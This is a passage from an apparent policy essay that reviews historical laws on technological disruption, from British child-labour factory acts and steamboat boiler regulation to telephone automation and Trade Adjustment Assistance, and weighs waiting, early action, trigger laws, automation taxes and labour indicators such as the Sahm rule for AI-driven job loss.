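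The 1833 act was effective only by comparison with the two before it, and the improvement did not last. The share was back above 10% by 1869. Tuttle finds it fairly convincing that the fines were too small, and enforcement too lax, to deter many employers. The Economic History Society's *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* cites recent research by You and Tertzakian, which found nearly 60,000 children under 13 still working in textile factories in 1851.

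Innes nonetheless thinks the 1802 act mattered. After it passed, reformers could argue that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for conditions in factories and only had to decide how far to go and by what method. The weak law may have made a stronger one easier to pass, although the stronger one took another 31 years.

All these acts protected people who worked with the new machines. Parliament did much less for the handloom weavers, whose trade the machines destroyed. It rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, and a royal commission that investigated their poverty around 1840 led to no programme of relief.

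### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion came less than a decade later, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1824 the Aetna blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill followed but failed in the House of Representatives. An explosion on the Helen McGregor killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, and another bill failed two years later.

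In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill that year, and the disaster persuaded the House to act. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, call the resulting act the first federal safety regulation, but also "rather toothless". Federal judges appointed inspectors to examine each boiler twice a year, but the act set no standard for the examination. An inspector's only pay for the work was $5 per examination from the boat's owner, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. The act also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

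Congress replaced this system in August 1852. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That figure may include fires and collisions, because data from Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. Under the new act, the government paid the inspectors. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which exposed weak metal without endangering passengers. They also licensed pilots and engineers. Owners in the east tended to oppose the act, but those in the west wanted the government to take over the cost of inspection.

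Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers each year, so the risk per person-mile can be compared over time. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. The table shows averages of their yearly rates.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44 |
| 1834–1838 | 23 |
| 1839–1843 | 10 |
| 1848–1852 | 8 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 |

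Steamboats were becoming safer long before any law, as builders improved boilers, pumps and gauges. The explosion rate also more than halved after the weak act of 1838. To separate the laws' effects from this trend, Langlois and colleagues accounted for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. They found no effect from the 1838 act and a large effect from the 1852 act. Their projections imply that about 131 explosions would have occurred between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, compared with the actual 47.

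In the same data, explosions on these rivers killed about 1,560 people from 1839 to 1852, while the weak act was in force. An effective law in 1838 would presumably have saved many of them. But the projected rate fell from more than four times the actual rate in 1853 to less than twice the actual rate in 1860, so safer boilers were gradually making the law less important.

Congress found it easier to pay for research than to agree on rules. After the Helen McGregor disaster, the Treasury funded the Franklin Institute to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water inside turned into explosive gas. The institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and many people kept believing wrong explanations until the Patent Office circulated long extracts in 1849. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have improved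 safety more than the regulations did.

### Telephone operators

Children in mills and passengers on steamboats needed protection from machines they worked beside or used. Telephone operators instead lost their jobs to a machine, almost all at once in any one city.

In the early twentieth century, operators connected nearly every American telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Inventors had developed a mechanical switch that let callers dial for themselves by the early 1890s, but AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began to adopt it only in 1919. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) explains that nearly everything else the company did depended on how operators worked, so it could not replace them without changing much of the business. In AT&T's system, 32% of telephones had dials in 1930 and 60% had them by 1940. The last exchange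 switched in 1978.

National figures would have shown telephone switchboards being replaced gradually over almost sixty years, but in a typical small city, technicians cut the wires to the switchboards and connected the new equipment within minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these local switches to measure what automation did to workers. They dated the switches from company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, and 261 of those cities had switched by 1940. They compared census results before and after each switch with results from cities that had not switched, and adjusted for larger cities tending to switch first. Similar places often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, for example, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939.

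When a city switched to automatic telephone dialing, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Almost all of them were white, American-born women, and the loss equaled nearly 2% of all jobs held by young women in that group. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so many more women had operating as their first job than held it at any one time.

#### The women who lost their jobs

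Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, even when the women's surnames had changed at marriage. They compared most of these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

Ten years later, women whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had. These averages understate the harm to women who wanted to stay, because many operators would have left within ten years anyway.

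A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after they lost their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found other work, and 27 had done neither.

#### The women who came after them

Young women who reached working age after the switch were just as likely to have jobs as those who reached it before. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, or restaurant jobs, which paid less. The youngest were the most likely to take restaurant jobs.

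Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations and found no sign that wages fell, although their data could not exclude a fall of up to 10%. The young women did not push other groups out of these occupations. Cheaper telephone service cannot have created the jobs, because rates usually went up after a switch. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They conclude that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Newcomers could also adapt more easily, because they had not spent years learning a skill that was no longer needed.

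This is good evidence for the people Tawil calls "excited", who expect AI to create more work than it destroys. But the switch eliminated only a small share of jobs, at a time when offices wanted more typists. AI could take over both operators' and typists' jobs within the same few years. And where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after a switch, which is a reason to worry about firms reorganising around AI during a recession.

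Feigenbaum and Gross do not describe any law to help displaced operators, though telephone companies asked local businesses to hire them. The first federal programme that could have given them an income was unemployment insurance, set up by a 1935 law. States began paying benefits between 1936 and 1939, too late for women who lost their jobs in the 1920s.

Officials could have seen most of these losses coming, because an exchange needed two or three years of preparation, including approval from regulators, new telephones and a new directory. A firm that already uses AI may need far less time to dismiss the people who check its work, and it does not have to tell the public.

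### Imports from China and Trade Adjustment Assistance

In one case, Congress passed a law to help displaced workers decades before the shock came. The shock was a rise in imports rather than a machine, but it also displaced large numbers of workers, and the programme missed most of the people it was meant to help even though it was already in place.

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, in the same act that let the president cut tariffs. The programme was meant to compensate workers who lost their jobs so that the country could gain from trade. According to Andrew Dunn, a law student writing on the blog OnLabor, it came to offer longer unemployment benefits, training, help with moving or finding work, and income support for older workers.

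The US government approved no workers' petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance until 1969, because workers had to show that a tariff cut was the main cause of higher imports and that those imports were the main cause of their layoff. Congress loosened the test in 1974.

#### The losses and how little the programme offset

China's exports grew quickly in the 1990s and faster still after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They measured an area's exposure by adding up, across industries,

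*area's share of the industry's US jobs × growth in US imports from China in that industry*

and dividing the total by the number of workers in the area. A town that made furniture therefore had high exposure, and one that lived on tourism had little.

American demand for a product can affect both imports and local jobs. To isolate the effect of China's growth as a producer, Autor, Dorn and Hanson therefore used the growth in China's exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries.

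An extra $1,000 of imports from China per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. These imports explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment in those years. Many of the people affected did not find other work nearby. A follow-up by the same economists, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), found that employment in the hardest-hit places was still depressed in 2019.

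The same $1,000 of imports reduced household earnings by about $549 a year per working-age adult. Government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per person, offsetting roughly a tenth of the loss. Disability insurance accounted for about $8 of that increase, and Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress had designed for this purpose, for 23 cents.

#### Proving the cause of a layoff

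One reason is that workers had to prove why they had lost their jobs. A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency sent a petition to the Labor Department, which investigated whether imports or a shift of production abroad had contributed importantly to the layoffs. A machinist whose factory lost its orders to a Chinese competitor could qualify, but not a waitress who lost her job at a nearby diner because the machinists stopped coming.

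Even workers who lost their jobs directly to trade could be ineligible for aid. Most service workers did not qualify before 2009. Under a 2002 law, workers whose factory moved to Mexico could qualify based on the move alone because the United States had a trade agreement with Mexico. If the factory moved to China, they also needed evidence that imports had risen or were likely to rise. Congress removed this requirement in 2009, after much of the harm had occurred. Workers would have the same difficulty proving eligibility under a law that pays only people displaced by AI.

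Workers who did get help may have gained a lot from it. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman compared similar workers who got different answers partly by luck, because some Labor Department investigators approved more petitions than others. Those who were approved earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. But an official evaluation by the research firm Mathematica in 2012 found that participants were earning less than comparable workers four years after losing their jobs. If Hyman is right, the programme's main fault was that it reached so few people.

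Congress let the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme lapse in June 2022, and since then only workers with earlier approvals have received benefits, according to Dunn. Ronald Reagan had cut the programme in the 1980s, and Barack Obama secured its last expansion in exchange for powers to negotiate trade deals. Tying it to trade deals probably made it vulnerable, because its supporters had little left to bargain with once Congress lost interest in new ones.

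In *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, the policy group Searchlight argues against copying the earlier programme's restrictive eligibility rules for AI. It proposes strengthening unemployment and re-employment programmes for all workers, whether or not they can prove that AI took their jobs. That would reach more people, but it would cost more, and some of the money would go to people whom AI had not affected.

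### How long the laws took

The dates below are approximate, especially those for when effects became widespread.

| Case | Technology worked | Effects widespread | First law | First effective law | Years from widespread effects to effective law | What brought the law about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | 1881 | 1920s | None for displaced workers | None | – | – |
| British cotton mills | 1769 | 1780s | 1802 | 1833 | About 50 | Reform campaign and royal commission |
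| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | About 1830 | 1838 | 1852 | About 22 | Deadly explosions |
| Telephone operators | Early 1890s | About 1930 | None for operators; unemployment insurance in 1935 | Unemployment insurance, paid from 1936 | About 6 | The Depression |
| Imports from China | 1990s (export growth) | 2000s | 1962, before the shock | None that matched the losses | – | A bargain over tariff cuts |

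In both areas of safety regulation, the first law depended on people who had little reason to enforce it. Unpaid visitors neglected the mills, and steamboat inspectors lived on fees from the owners whose boats they inspected. The more effective laws paid inspectors from public funds. A trigger law could fail similarly if it switched on a benefit that no agency had the staff, software or money to deliver. Trade Adjustment Assistance had staff and money, but its eligibility rules excluded most of the people who were losing income.

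Job loss is harder to legislate for than a boiler explosion. Nobody doubted what had killed the passengers of the steamboat Moselle, and an inspector can test a boiler before it bursts. The long delays of the nineteenth century are also weak evidence of how fast a modern legislature could move, because in 1802 Parliament had no factory inspectors, no register of births and hardly any statistics on employment.

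These cases also make early action look better than it may be, because historians write more about delays that hurt people than about warnings that legislatures ignored without harm. Banks began installing cash machines around 1970, which seemed likely to eliminate tellers' jobs. Congress passed no law to protect tellers, and their number in the United States grew for decades, partly because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them.

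In 1962 Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, largely to retrain workers whom automation was expected to displace. Unemployment then fell from 5.5% that year to 3.8% in 1966, and the expected wave of displaced workers did not arrive in that period. The money was not necessarily wasted, as the programme turned mainly to training poor and young people who had trouble finding work.

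## Acting now, waiting, or legislating conditionally

Parliament was decades late in protecting children in cotton mills, while in 1962 Congress prepared for a wave of automation that did not arrive. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments find it hard to avoid both mistakes, a problem known as the **Collingridge dilemma**. While a technology is new, they can easily change how people use it, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing anything is slow and expensive.

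Suppose a legislature considers requiring a person to check every contract that AI drafts. The rule would cost little today because most firms already check, but it might protect nobody. In ten years the legislature may know exactly whom the rule would have protected, but by then the firms will have dismissed their checkers and cut their prices to match.

The dilemma is milder for cash benefits, which a government can start at any time, than for policies that try to change who owns what. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a government introducing the same wealth tax at different dates. The later the tax starts, the more unequal the economy ends up, and each further delay adds more inequality than the one before. The simulation assumes a level of AI profits, so it is better evidence that delay increases inequality than of how much.

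### The case for waiting

Few firms have changed their workforce because of AI so far. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs* cites Census Bureau data showing that about 20% of American firms use AI. Only 5% report any effect on employment, with as many gains as losses. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

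A legislature that acts on so little evidence may fund the wrong kind of help. Tawil notes that the benefits of one important American retraining programme faded, partly because the skills it taught went out of date. This could happen faster with AI, since a skill that complements AI this year may be automated the next. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* says that earlier workplace technologies eventually created new kinds of entry-level work, and concludes that designing policy around permanent damage would be premature.

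Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to spread over decades, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They warn that drastic measures could make things much worse. Forecasts of AI's social effects have a mixed record. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened, while hardly anyone foresaw that flattering chatbots would harm some users.

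But the drastic measures they have in mind are responses to superintelligent AI, not unemployment benefits. A reviewer for Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, counts labour displacement as a present harm and thinks their argument does not extend to laws on such harms. Tawil finds that people with the patient view generally favour "wait and see", but many would still improve the data and make limited repairs to the safety net.

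How much a legislature learns by waiting depends on whether calm years look different when a shock is coming. Suppose it starts with a 30% estimate of the chance of a shock. If one is coming, unemployment still stays low this year with a probability of 90%, because most firms haven't reached their reliability thresholds. If none is coming, that probability is 95%. After a calm year, the legislature should put the chance of a shock at

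*(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.29*

The legislature has waited a year and learned almost nothing. It would learn more from figures on how much time people spend checking AI's work, but the main Census survey covers only whether firms use AI or plan to. Waiting mostly uses up time unless the government gets better data, perhaps as Tawil suggests, by having the Labor Department work with AI developers and payroll companies.

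A legislature might also wait because it trusts itself to respond quickly. During the pandemic, Western governments injected stimulus worth more than 6% of GDP, and employment soon recovered. The Daily Star's *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* cites this as proof that governments can deal with a collapse in spending. It doubts that they would do so again for AI, because deficits are already high, voters remember the inflation that followed, and job loss from AI would be a more diffuse threat than a virus.

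### The case for acting now

Some of the harm from a fast shock may be permanent, so help that comes two years late may do less good than help that comes on time. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models displaced workers who need retraining when places are limited. In the model, faster adoption displaces the same number of people over a shorter period, and some of those who cannot get a place leave the labour force permanently.

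For example, suppose a country can retrain 100,000 people a year and AI displaces a million. If the job losses are spread over ten years, everyone gets a place, but if they happen over two, 800,000 people are still waiting at the end of the second year. A legislature that had already paid for more places could have helped many of them, although it would have had to guess what to teach.

Acting early can also produce rules about the wrong things, as Anthropic found with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that if a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95% of its effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies.

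For this reason, Anthropic at first supported laws that only required AI companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, including requiring mandatory outside testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models. These rules would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not job loss.

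On jobs, Amodei proposes better measurement, then incentives such as wage insurance, which replaces part or all of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. He would accept some economic waste from these incentives, since AI should make the economy richer overall. Long-term income support for much of the workforce would follow only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. This order is reasonable if the evidence arrives well before the harm. But governments began with disclosure on safety, and Amodei worries that even the new measures there are at least a year behind the technology. A similar delay on jobs would leave many people without help.

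### Adaptive laws

The law professor Martin Skladany thinks legislatures can decide now without acting now. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, proposes that they pass laws for several possible futures and let events determine which ones take effect. He combines three devices:

- A **decision tree** sets out different laws for different outcomes. If job losses mount, the government might pay extra unemployment benefits or a universal wage and raise taxes on the rich. If jobs grow, it might improve sick leave and cut subsidies to companies.
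- A **trigger**, as in a trigger law, switches a whole measure on at once.
- A **sliding scale** changes the size of a measure gradually, for example by raising taxes on the wealthy as incomes become more unequal.

The difference between a trigger and a sliding scale matters most when the statistics are slightly wrong. Suppose one law adds 26 weeks of unemployment benefits once unemployment reaches 6%, and another adds two weeks for every tenth of a percentage point above 5%. If officials report 6.0% when the true rate is 5.8%, the first law adds 26 weeks when it should add none, while the second adds 20 weeks instead of 16. Sliding scales make false alarms cheaper, but they start with very little help, which is a drawback when job loss is sudden.

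Skladany expects three benefits from adaptive laws. Governments could act before a problem becomes too large to manage. Politicians could no longer use uncertainty about which forecast is right as an excuse for delay. Companies would know in advance how the rules will change, which should make planning easier.

The last benefit is doubtful because Skladany also says that legislators could amend these laws whenever technology or society changes, and a company cannot rely on a rule that the next Congress may rewrite. The trees could also become too large. A law that provides for three outcomes at each of four stages has 81 paths, and legislators would have to bargain over many measures that will never take effect. Skladany does not say how many lost jobs would count as mounting losses, or who would measure them. A workable law would probably have one or two branches, with a numerical threshold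 for each.

Still, an agreed number would help with Leicht's worry that early warnings will lose credibility during the calm years. Leicht wants people who expect mass displacement to state in advance what would show that it has begun, in terms sceptics can check. A trigger does this and also commits the sceptics to the same test.

A conditional law also needs some spending before its condition is met. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security policy on what AI can do in tests, but labour policy on observed effects such as displacement and falling wages. It also warns that workers will go unprotected if governments start to build "shock absorbers" only after displacement has appeared. A government can base labour policy on observed effects and still heed this warning if it prepares the staff, software and eligibility rules in advance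 and starts payments only when the condition is met.

### The three courses in numbers

A simple example shows when each course is best. The figures are illustrative and could be in billions of dollars. A shock comes with probability *q*, and each year without a response to it costs 60. The example leaves out the cost of responding after a shock because it is the same in every case.

- **Waiting** means a delay of two years if the shock comes, so the expected cost is 120*q*.
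- **Acting now** costs 40 whether or not the shock comes, and avoids the delay.
- **A conditional law** costs 6.5 for drafting and false alarms. If the shock comes, payments start after half a year, so the expected cost is 6.5 + 30*q*.

If these were the figures, the conditional law would be better than waiting whenever *q* is above about 7%. It would also be better than acting now at any probability, because it would cost only 36.5 even if the shock were certain.

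The second result assumes that the trigger always works. If it misses half of all shocks, and the legislature then takes the usual two years to act, the average delay is a year and a quarter and the expected cost rises to 6.5 + 75*q*. Waiting is best when *q* is below about 14%, acting now is best when it is above about 45%, and the conditional law is best in between.

| Chance of a shock | Waiting | Acting now | Conditional law, trigger always works | Conditional law, trigger misses half |
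|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 40 | 8 | 10.3 |
| 10% | 12 | 40 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 30% | 36 | 40 | 15.5 | 29 |
| 60% | 72 | 40 | 24.5 | 51.5 |

If the trigger always works, the conditional law is the best choice both for a legislator who puts the chance of a shock at 10% and for one who puts it at 60%, so people who disagree about AI could vote for the same law. With the poor trigger, the first legislator would rather wait and the second would rather act now. If the trigger misses more than about 78% of shocks, the conditional law is not the best choice, however likely a shock is. If a later legislature suspends the law just as it takes effect, the damage is the same as if the trigger had missed the shock.

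If the agencies take a year instead of six months to start paying, acting now is cheaper than even the perfect trigger when *q* is above about 56%.

The case for waiting is much stronger if job loss is gradual. Suppose each year without a response costs 10 instead of 60. Waiting then costs at most 20, so acting now for 40 is never worthwhile. The conditional law with a perfect trigger beats waiting only when *q* is above about 43%. SIEPR makes the same point more generally, saying that a transformation over three years is a different policy problem from one over twenty.

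The example assumes that an early law prevents all of the damage from delay, which favors acting now. A law that trains people for the wrong jobs would cost 40 and still leave much of the harm. The example also assumes that Congress can agree on a response within two years, which favors waiting.

### Slowing adoption

All three courses take the speed of job loss as given. A legislature could also try to slow the losses, so that fewer people need new work at the same time. Amodei wants policy to do this, for example through tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. Economists have also studied temporary taxes on automation, and in two recent models such a tax does more good than harm.

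#### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from two difficulties that displaced workers face: moving to another occupation takes time, and they cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. They are permanently less productive in the new occupation because some of their skills do not carry over. Their income falls when their job is automated and partly recovers later, so they are poorest in the early years.

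A clerk in this position might gladly give up $1,500 in ten years for $1,000 today, but no bank will make the loan. Slower automation is a similar trade. It keeps clerks' wages up for longer, but the economy produces somewhat less for a while. Firms have no reason to consider this trade when deciding how fast to automate, so they automate too quickly. This argument holds even if the government does not care about inequality.

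Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. In the model, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax and in 22 years with the best tax on investment in automation. That tax starts at about 5%, rises to around 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

Workers whose jobs are automated gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Workers in other occupations lose 0.19%, and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, or about $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. That is small, but giving workers whose jobs are automated the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $1.1 trillion, about forty times the long-run value of the Trade Adjustment Assistance budget.

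#### A tax that fades as workers move

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar policy for a different reason. In their model, a new technology lowers wages in some jobs, and the people in them find their way into other work at a slow, steady rate. Their government does care that an extra dollar is worth more to someone whose income has fallen. For one group of disrupted workers, the best tax rate on the technology is roughly

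*(their total wages ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to them) × (% fall in their wages when use of the technology rises by 1%)*

Suppose the wages of workers in disrupted jobs add up to twice the spending on the technology, a dollar is worth 25% more to these workers than to the average person, and 1% more of the technology lowers their wages by 0.15%. The tax on the technology is then 2 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 7.5%. The full formula adds a similar term for workers who gain. As people leave the disrupted jobs, fewer workers benefit from the tax, so the tax falls towards zero.

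Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of affected workers in the United States moved out of routine jobs each year. The best tax on automation would have been 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, and then declined. It would have turned these workers' loss of 1% to 3% into a gain of up to 1%. A similar tax on Chinese imports would have helped much less. Workers in the exposed industries lost the equivalent of 9.5% to 12% of their consumption, and some would have lost nearly 9% even with the best tax.

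This argument supports taxing the use of a technology rather than holding back research. A small tax discourages only the uses that were barely worthwhile, so it wastes little, and the government can distribute the revenue. Slower technical progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo found no overall gain from slower progress in either case, even without a tax. They also found that a government able to pay exactly the workers who lost out would not need to tax the technology, though experience with Trade Adjustment Assistance suggests that those workers are hard to identify.

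*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives another reason to tax automation. A firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings, but its former workers spend less at every firm. If a layoff saves one of ten equal firms $10,000 and costs the ten $30,000 in total, that firm bears only $3,000 of the cost and gains $7,000 overall. If all ten do the same, each ends up $20,000 worse off. In the paper's model, only a tax on automation solves this, while a universal basic income, retraining and taxes on capital do not. The problem arises only if AI displaces people faster than they can find other work, which has not yet happened.

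#### Lost output and foreign competition

Critics usually object that such taxes make a country poorer. In both models the tax does reduce output for a while, and the gains depend on getting the tax roughly right. Lehr and Restrepo also assume that the pace of technological improvement doesn't depend on how many firms use the technology. If firms make AI better by using it, a tax would slow future improvements as well.

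Foreign competition is a more serious problem for work that is easily delivered over the internet, such as translation, than for local services such as medical reception. If American translation firms pay a tax on AI and foreign firms do not, publishers can send their books abroad for translation. American translators then lose the work anyway, and the government collects no tax on it. Congress could tax AI services sold to American customers wherever the seller is based, but it would struggle to tell whether a finished translation was made with AI.

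Tawil adds that current American policy is to speed up the adoption of AI, which some policymakers consider essential for beating China. A tax would work against that policy. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that neglecting workers could weaken public support for American leadership in AI.

A tax of this size might also do very little, because AI is so cheap compared with the people it replaces. In the earlier 20-step example, AI costs 10 per job and the person who checks it costs 20. A 10% tax raises the cost of AI to 11 whether or not anyone checks the work, so it doesn't affect when the firm dismisses the checker. To delay the dismissal, the government would have to tax only unchecked work or reward the firm for keeping the checker. Beraja and Zorzi suggest that governments could instead make firms pay severance or higher payroll taxes after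 layoffs caused by automation. This would target the dismissal more directly, but it would require proof that automation was the cause.

A legislature could attach a tax on automation to a trigger, but the timing would be a problem. In both models, the tax has much of its effect in the first decade, before most displaced workers have moved. Firms that saw the indicator approaching the trigger would also have a reason to automate before the tax began. Benefits for displaced workers don't have this timing problem, so they are better suited to a conditional law.

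## Choosing what sets off a trigger law

A conditional law helps only if its trigger fires when it should. In the example with three courses of action, many legislators preferred waiting or acting now when the trigger missed half of all shocks. How often a real trigger would fail depends on how legislators write it, and above all on the statistic they choose.

### The parts of a trigger law

Suppose a law requires every state to pay 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits once the unemployment rate published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics has averaged at least 6% for three months, and to stop when the average falls below 5%. The law's **indicator**, the statistic it depends on, is the three-month average unemployment rate, and its threshold is 6%. The bureau certifies that the condition has been met simply by publishing its figures.

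A lower threshold would produce more **false alarms**, in which the trigger fires without the harm legislators had in mind, and a higher one would produce more **missed alarms**, in which the harm comes but the trigger doesn't fire. The gap between 6% and 5% matters because benefits that started and ended at the same rate could switch on and off every few months if unemployment hovered around 6%.

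The law could instead let the labour secretary decide whether the condition exists. The secretary could consider things the statistic misses, but could also stall for political reasons. Automatic certification avoids such stalling but gives politicians a reason to interfere with the statistic. In August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it reported weak job growth, and a trigger that releases billions of dollars would give a president another reason to care who runs the bureau. The law also has to say what happens in months with no unemployment rate, such as October 2025.

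### The Sahm rule

The best-known ready-made trigger comes from the economist Claudia Sahm, who devised it at the Federal Reserve. According to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*, the aim was to detect a recession fast enough to start automatic stimulus. The definition in Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* compares two averages:

*Sahm indicator = average unemployment rate over the latest three months − lowest such average in the previous 12 months*

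A value of at least 0.50 percentage points signals the start of a recession. Averaging over three months makes the rule less sensitive to one odd month, and measuring from a recent low lets it work whether normal unemployment is 4% or 6%. *Dashboard Charts* notes that the threshold has coincided with the early months of every US recession since 1970.

The rule then gave a false alarm. In May, June and July 2024 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60%, so the indicator reached 0.53, but no recession followed. Sahm cautioned at the time that the rule might be overstating the weakness, partly because immigration had brought many new jobseekers into the labour force, which can raise unemployment even if employers are not dismissing anyone.

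Lowering the threshold to catch trouble sooner would have made this worse. At 0.30, the rule would have fired by March 2024 and again in January 2026, when Sahm's real-time figure was exactly 0.30. Unemployment then fell, and the *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* was at 0.00 by September 2026.

For AI job loss, the Sahm rule's main weakness is that it measures change over about a year. Suppose unemployment rises by 0.04 points a month for five years, from 4% to 6.4%. The indicator never gets above 0.48, so the trigger never fires. If unemployment instead jumps from 4% to 7% in one month and stays there, the rule fires at once, as a legislature worried about sudden displacement would want. But 14 months later the low of the previous year is also 7%, and the indicator is back at zero. A law that stopped paying then would cut people off while unemployment was still 7%. The Sahm rule may be a good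 way to start benefits in a fast shock, but the level of unemployment is a better guide to when to end them.

### What the unemployment rate leaves out

Suppose that out of 100 adults, 62 are in the labour force and 59.2 have jobs. The other 2.8 are looking for work, so the unemployment rate is 2.8 ÷ 62, or 4.5%. If AI then displaces three of the workers, the effect on the unemployment rate depends on whether they look for new jobs.

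| | Labour force | Looking for work | Unemployment rate | Adults with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 62 | 2.8 | 4.5% | 59.2% |
| All three keep looking | 62 | 5.8 | 9.4% | 56.2% |
| Two give up | 60 | 3.8 | 6.3% | 56.2% |
| All three give up | 59 | 2.8 | 4.7% | 56.2% |

A law with a 7% threshold would take effect only if all three kept looking for work. If all three gave up, even the Sahm rule would not be triggered. People may be especially likely to give up if AI has taken over their whole occupation, because their field would have no jobs left to apply for.

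People leaving the labour force may have lowered the unemployment rate slightly in November 2026. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month. If all of those people had been looking for work in October, their departure alone would explain the rate's fall of about a tenth of a point.

Changes in immigration can exaggerate or hide weakness in the job market. In 2024 an influx of jobseekers helped to set off the Sahm rule when there was no recession. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker, who says that with net immigration near zero, job growth of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. With so few newcomers, the rule might not fire even if employers created hardly any jobs.

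The share of adults with jobs falls by the same three points in every case in the table, so it isn't distorted when people give up looking for work. It also falls as the population ages, but a law could mostly correct for this by counting only people aged 25 to 54. That would leave out the young workers whom AI seems to have affected first, so a legislature might want a separate figure for them.

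### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

An indicator can move before job losses, at about the same time or afterwards. The table compares seven that a legislature might use.

| Indicator | Speed | Revision | Ease of manipulation | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading** | | | | |
| AI reliability in tests | Possibly years before job loss | Scores rarely change, but tests become outdated | High, because developers can prepare for a test | Direct, but says little about jobs |
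| AI use at work | Before job loss | Depends on definitions | High if reporting is voluntary | Direct, but help and replacement can look alike |
| Token sales | Before job loss | Little, but prices change quickly | Moderate, because firms can run their own models | Direct, but says little about jobs |
| **Coincident** | | | | |
| Layoff notices | Often 60 to 90 days before the layoff | Little | High if the employer states the cause | Only what the employer admits |
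| Hiring in exposed occupations | Within months | Depends on the sample and adjustments | Low | Statistical |
| **Lagging** | | | | |
| Unemployment | About a week after the month ends | Little | Low | None |
| Labour's share of income | Quarterly | Large, sometimes years later | Low | None |

Leading indicators offer the most warning, but they measure the technology, so a legislature has to guess what employers will do with it. Suppose Congress had passed a law in October 2025 to start benefits when the best score on the Remote Labor Index reached 40%. The threshold would have looked far off, but benefits would have started thirteen months later, while unemployment was low.

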